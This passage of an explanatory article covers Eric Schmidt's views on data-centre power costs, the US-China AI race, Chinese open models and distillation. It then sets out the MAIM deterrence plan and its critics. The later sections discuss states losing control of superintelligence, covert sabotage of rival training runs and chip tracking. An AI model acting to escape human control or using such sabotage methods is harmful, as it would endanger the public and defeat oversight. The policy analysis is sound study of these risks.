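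In March 2026 Schmidt put the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity at about $50 billion, so 92 GW would cost $4.6 trillion. Writing that off over three or four years would cost between $1.15 trillion and $1.5 trillion a year. He rounded the total up to $5 trillion over five years, asked whether America could raise it, and answered "Yeah". He praised American financiers for funding the industry's dreams "whether they work or not", but did not say where the revenue would come from.

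The same sums help explain why companies try so hard to get power. At an illustrative $80 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt running all year costs about $700 million, roughly a twentieth of the annual depreciation on the equipment it powers. An owner with $50 billion of idle chips could afford several times the usual price for electricity. A long wait for a connection could stop such a project, but high electricity prices are unlikely to.

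### Will efficiency cut the demand?

One of the hosts asked in July why investors were not putting as much money into making computing a thousand times more efficient. Schmidt said they were, and that he heard a pitch from a new chip start-up every week or so. But he did not expect this to reduce demand. He quoted an old industry saying, "Grove giveth and Gates taketh away", meaning that Andy Grove's Intel would make faster chips and Bill Gates's Microsoft would write software that used up the gain.

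If answering a question took a tenth as much electricity, for example, power use would fall unless people asked at least ten times as many questions.

Schmidt replied in March 2026 that people find new uses for cheaper computing, so they end up needing more power. Diamandis called this the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. The paradox holds only when use grows faster than efficiency.

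Besides the long reasoning that newer models do, there is other evidence that AI meets this condition for now. In July the host with the voice-agent companies, probably Blundin, said that a sales or service call was worth between $10 and $1,000 while the computing cost 10 to 20 cents, so his customers would gladly buy much more computing to improve the conversation. The grid power supplied to data centres also rose by a quarter in 2025, despite any efficiency gains.

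However, Schmidt himself gave a counterexample in July, when he said American electricity demand had declined for a while because of conservation. Efficiency reduced demand in that case because people wanted only so much light and heating. Nobody yet knows whether demand for AI has a similar limit.

Companies could also get more work out of the power capacity they already have, at least when their customers can wait. The Berkeley study assumes that in 2030, AI servers answering users' requests will run at only 20 per cent of their maximum computing capability. In one scenario, the researchers raise that to 30 per cent and assume that idle servers draw more power too. Electricity use rises to 782 TWh, but the data centres don't need bigger grid connections.

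### Power in China, the Gulf and space

America is trying to expand its electricity supply after 15 to 20 years of flat demand. The Berkeley figures imply that total American use will grow by about a third between 2024 and 2030. China never stopped building, and according to Ray Data Co, Schmidt said in the November episode that it had installed 172 GW of solar power in one year. Solar panels typically average 15 to 25 per cent of their rated output, so this is equivalent to 26 to 43 GW running constantly, enough to cover at least half of the six-year growth that the Berkeley researchers expect from American data centres. At the April hearing, Congressman Bob Latta also cited a report of another 94.5 GW of new Chinese power from what the record calls "cogeneration", possibly a mishearing of "coal generation".

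If American supply falls short, Schmidt expects some of the computing to go abroad. He told the TED audience to "think Canada" because of its hydroelectric power, and in November he suggested that companies might train some models in the Middle East. In July he had said that he generally supported data centres in the Arab world "assuming they work", but wondered what would happen if someone misused them to train models. A shortage of American electricity may therefore affect where AI companies build more than how much they build.

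By March 2026 he also favoured data centres in space, cheerfully explaining that this was because he part-owned a rocket company. Sunlight there offers what he called "infinite power", but space has no air to carry heat away, and radiation is a problem for the equipment. Even a perfect radiator at 60°C sheds only about 700 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need around 1.4 square kilometres of radiator. Blundin thought engineers had largely solved the cooling. Schmidt said engineers understood the technology, and that the open question was whether it made business sense when a site on the ground has fibre-optic cables and "it's not shaking too much".

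## How did he see the AI race between the United States and China?

In the July 2025 episode of Moonshots, Schmidt admitted that he had underestimated China. He said he had been "clearly wrong" a year earlier when he said it was two years behind.

He had made the claim more than once. In an undated Bloomberg interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*, he put the American lead at "two or three years probably" and called that an eternity. According to CEOInterviews, he withdrew a similar estimate in another interview, about his new book, because of Alibaba's Qwen and one other Chinese model. If the book was *Genesis*, he may have changed his mind before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek, the Chinese lab he talked about most in July.

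### How China closed the gap

Schmidt said that DeepSeek released a slightly better model a week after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top of the rankings. He said DeepSeek had trained it on chips already in China, including stolen ones and Huawei's Ascend processors.

American companies complained that DeepSeek had cheated by using distillation. Schmidt explained that a developer asks a large model 10,000 questions and trains another model on the answers. In November he said this gave about the same results for 1 per cent of the original training cost, according to Ray Data Co. That figure excludes the cost of first building the stronger model. Distillation helps explain how a lab can follow closely on a small budget, but not how it could take the lead, as Schmidt believed DeepSeek briefly had.

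Schmidt said the American chip controls had slowed China down, but Chinese companies still seemed to get many of the restricted chips. They could also get more out of weaker chips. His example was "test-time training", in which a model keeps learning while people use it, so less depends on one enormous training run. China also had plenty of electricity, so if it got the chips, he expected "one heck of a race".

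By May 2026, Schmidt thought the gap had shrunk to about six months. In the talk published as *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, he said the chip controls had become less effective because Chinese engineers were making up for slow hardware with clever software. He also said that a year earlier he had thought China was one to two years behind, which would mean he still believed this weeks before he told *Moonshots* he had been wrong. The transcript gives the price of an American data centre in yen, so it was probably translated, and the translation may have introduced the error.

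US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more confident than Schmidt, saying in a clip played in June on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the Chinese were "trailing substantially". Schmidt's estimate has held up better. In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were some months behind the leading American models. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its maker, the Chinese lab Moonshot, has no connection to the podcast.

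Moonshot's situation also suggests that chips still matter and that clever software cannot fully make up for a shortage of them. Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which let them use the chips without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely, according to unnamed sources quoted in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

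Schmidt called six months "an instant" in his industry, but he had told founders in July 2025 that a rival only a few months behind could lose for good because the leader keeps learning faster. He never reconciled the two claims. If the second also holds for countries, China's position is much worse than "six months" suggests.

### Two different races

In September 2025 Schmidt said on the *All-In* podcast that he had been wrong to assume China and the United States were pursuing the same goal in AI. He now thought the Chinese were "very focused on taking AI and applying it to everything" (quoted in R&D World), while American companies concentrated on AGI. He wanted America to compete in consumer apps and robots as well. He had seen robot makers in Shanghai and thought they were trying to repeat China's success with electric cars. He also warned about the "996" schedule of working 9 a.m.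 to 9 p.m., six days a week.

On stage in Saudi Arabia in October, in the episode with Fei-Fei Li (Moonshots (2025)), Schmidt said America had a "huge lead" in the giant data centres from which he expected any superintelligence to come, because American investors could finance them and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could make the chips. He put China second because it had neither advantage, and said nobody else was close. He advised other governments to choose a side, "hopefully" the American one, and praised Saudi Arabia for doing so. He said energy was expensive in Europe, but that Europe could build data centres abroad, as France was doing with Abu Dhabi. He had no answer for most of Africa, which he expected to fall further behind.

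In November he told Blundin that export controls would probably let America win the race to AGI, while China would dominate robots and clean-energy hardware. This is hard to reconcile with the doubts he expressed about the controls in July, unless the controls restrict China's supply of chips more than the quality of its best model. A Chinese lab with a modest supply of chips might train a model close to the best American one, but it could not run a million copies of that model as AI researchers.

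He made his argument about robots in a *Time* article that Diamandis asked him about in March 2026. He explained that a robot is essentially a brain attached to actuators, the small motors that move its joints, and that factories supplying electric cars already make such motors. According to The Singju Post, he expected China to win "at least for very low cost" robots. He did not include expensive or industrial models in that prediction, and he said the cheap ones were still "fun toys". But he thought America had made a mistake by letting China dominate electric cars, and that Americans could not see how good Chinese cars were because the US government keeps those cars out.

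The timing of AGI determines which of these races matters more. If the San Francisco consensus is right, a lead of a few months at the right moment could be decisive. If AGI takes longer, the country that puts ordinary AI into its factories and shops will have years to profit from it. Schmidt expects AGI to take longer than people in San Francisco do, so China's approach is a good one if his forecast is right.

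### Free models from China

Schmidt's other worry was that China gives its models away. In July he said that every country outside the West would probably end up using open models because they would seem cheaper. American companies keep their best models closed because a company that spends $50 billion on a data centre needs revenue to pay for it. He assumed the Chinese government would cover that cost in China. Leadership in open-source AI would then pass from America to China, which he called "a big deal".

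He had raised this earlier, in a January 2025 article for *The Washington Post* that urged America to invest in open-source AI to compete with DeepSeek, according to Nolan's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). He also supports open source in general. That July he appeared with Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, at a conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025) described their conversation as a call for more cooperation and as praise for what open models had done for innovation.

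He did not say exactly what China would gain. A government that runs DeepSeek on its own computers does not have to send China any money or data. China might still gain influence, because local engineers would build their products around Chinese models and the models' answers on politics would reflect their developers' choices. That influence would last only as long as Chinese labs kept publishing models.

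In March 2026 Schmidt said China's approach was "all open source, open weights". That was too sweeping, because Alibaba was already withholding the weights of its top models, such as Qwen3-Max. It did the same in November with Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). Chinese companies may face the same pressure to recover their costs that Schmidt saw in American ones.

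### Ten data centres or a billion copies

In July Schmidt described two ways the world might look in five to ten years. In the first there are about ten top models, perhaps five in America, three in China and two elsewhere (he said he was making the numbers up). Each runs in a data centre that uses several gigawatts, and governments have taken control of them all because the stakes are too high. He compared these sites to an American plutonium storage base he had visited, which is inside another base and has even more machine guns. He thought this world would be stable because everyone would know where the data centres were and one president could telephone another.

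In the second scenario, the technology improves until a small server can run a model just as capable. Such servers, running open-source models, would spread everywhere, and Schmidt said "we have no control regime for that". America and China could still deter each other, but terrorists or North Korea could have the same technology.

He pointed to the Memphis cluster that trained Elon Musk's Grok as evidence for the first future. It had 200,000 GPUs at about $50,000 each, or $10 billion of hardware in one building. But he doubted that the models would stay in ten places. Each model would have smaller versions nearly as intelligent, so there would be a hundred, then a thousand, and eventually a billion models of different sizes. A phone might run one that was a thousand or ten thousand times smaller than the best model and still very powerful.

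Distillation would also have weakened a rule that the Biden administration planned and the Trump administration dropped. As Schmidt described it, the rule would have regulated only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whether open or closed. A developer could have stayed below that limit by training a small model on a large one's answers.

Schmidt named three dangers to Blundin in November: misinformation, cyberattacks and engineered diseases. He thought disease would be the hardest to contain. In July he had said that a system that knows you well enough can learn to convince you of anything, and he asked what would happen to democracy once advertisers, politicians and criminals all had such a system. He also imagined a cyberattack that no human could have thought of, so nobody had prepared for it. He said American companies tested their models carefully for biological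 and nuclear risks, but the law did not require all of those tests.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how quickly the cyber risk is spreading. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous version had scored 33 per cent. Moonshot published the weights in November, so anyone with suitable hardware can now run a model far better at hacking than its predecessor, and the lab cannot withdraw it.

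Schmidt has said that governments may not act until something goes badly wrong. In March 2026 Diamandis asked whether he still thought the world might need a modest "Chernobyl-like" event that killed people. Schmidt said yes, but added that he was describing what might happen, not what he wanted. He imagined a biological or nuclear attack, "hopefully a small one", after which American and Chinese leaders would meet and admit that they shared the problem.

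### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Schmidt had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which sets out a plan for avoiding a war between the two countries over AI. His co-authors were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They named the plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

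"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper Schmidt co-wrote, argues that a state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals. If the state loses control of the system, everyone is at risk. If it keeps control, it might develop weapons that end nuclear deterrence, such as a way to find every hidden submarine or a missile shield that makes retaliation impossible. Its rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

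They also have the means. A rival could hack into a data centre and quietly spoil a training run or, at the extreme, bomb the building. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* also lists the energy infrastructure as a possible target. The threat alone could deter a project, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that the great powers are already in this position. To make it safer, they want those powers to agree in advance how a confrontation would escalate, let rivals see more of what happens in data centres, and build those centres far from cities.

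On *Moonshots*, Schmidt played China and Diamandis played America to explain how the two countries could deter each other. In his scenario, America is ahead and does something that threatens China's sovereignty, so China is tempted to slow America down with a cyberattack. "We have to engineer it", Schmidt said, so that America can do the same to China, and then both will be careful.

His co-author Hendrycks describes MAIM differently. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that it "doesn't depend on retaliation". Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat to strike back after an attack, whereas under MAIM a country strikes before its rival's project is finished, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The country therefore has to know how close its rival is to finishing, which is much harder than detecting a missile strike.

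This is one reason the plan needs governments to know where the chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which states learned to track because nobody could build a bomb without it. They want chips to report their location, and Schmidt said the cryptography for this would be easy to add. Tracking would also help keep chips away from terrorists. But it works only if the manufacturer cooperates, and America has no obvious way to make Huawei do so. Tracking would also do little about a model small enough to run on ordinary servers, so MAIM suits the first of Schmidt's two futures.

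Schmidt admitted that it also assumes China will have enough computing power and that both countries will reach superintelligence at about the same time. He compared the moment to 1938, the year he gave for Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb reaching the president (it was 1939). He said a wise adviser would have foreseen that both sides would get the bomb and have to negotiate, and would have started that conversation early.

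### What the critics say

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is such a clear red line, and that AI research has no equivalent. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also calls for a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond, and finds that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

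Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM has a red line, "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs with no human involvement. They add that a vague line can still work. American generals have said they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "enough", and no rival has tested them. But everyone would notice a cyberattack that took down the power grid. Labs are handing over their research to AI gradually, so a foreign spy could easily miss the point at which people were no longer involved.

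Hendrycks and Khoja also answer David Abecassis, who thinks the change from recursion to superintelligence might take only days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. They reply that most projections range from months to years, and that inspections would give earlier warning. States would first have to agree to those inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fear of sabotage to persuade them, and it might, but deterrence would then have to work reasonably well before the inspections that are supposed to make it reliable.

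Iskander Rehman of the think tank RAND and his colleagues worry that a state acting on poor intelligence about a rival might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They suggest that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. The risk of such a war is a reason to want rules, but they also expect countries to become more accepting of sabotage, which could make a mistaken attack more likely.

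Rehman and his colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. If winning is worth 100 times what the state would lose through sabotage, trying is worthwhile unless rivals have about a 99 per cent chance of stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because it would push the state towards less risky methods and make it spend money on protection. They also think that few governments would press on if they expected rivals to keep escalating. But deterrence would then depend on fear of the wider conflict that MAIM is meant to prevent.

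### Kissinger's advice and the talks of 2026

When Blundin asked what Kissinger would have done differently at the start of the Cold War, Schmidt talked about Kissinger's childhood in Nazi Germany and his lifelong effort to prevent another such catastrophe. On China, Kissinger advised not to "poke the bear" or talk too much about Taiwan. He feared that one side would start a war over something small, as happened in 1914. Bombing a data centre would be a much bigger provocation than anything Kissinger warned about, and Schmidt did not explain how MAIM fits with his friend's advice.

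Kissinger also started "track two" dialogues, in which people outside government discuss what officials cannot, and Schmidt takes part in one. He insists China is a competitor and "not enemy", though he also says he wants America to win. In May 2026 he said a formal agreement would be difficult because one side could secretly build something better and then break the deal to get ahead. He compared this problem to OPEC, the oil producers' cartel.

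The two governments have started talking without a Chernobyl-like disaster to prompt them. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel resembles the phone call between presidents that Schmidt had imagined.

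Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, the month the new chip rule took effect. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement included this, so each side can decide later what it agreed to.
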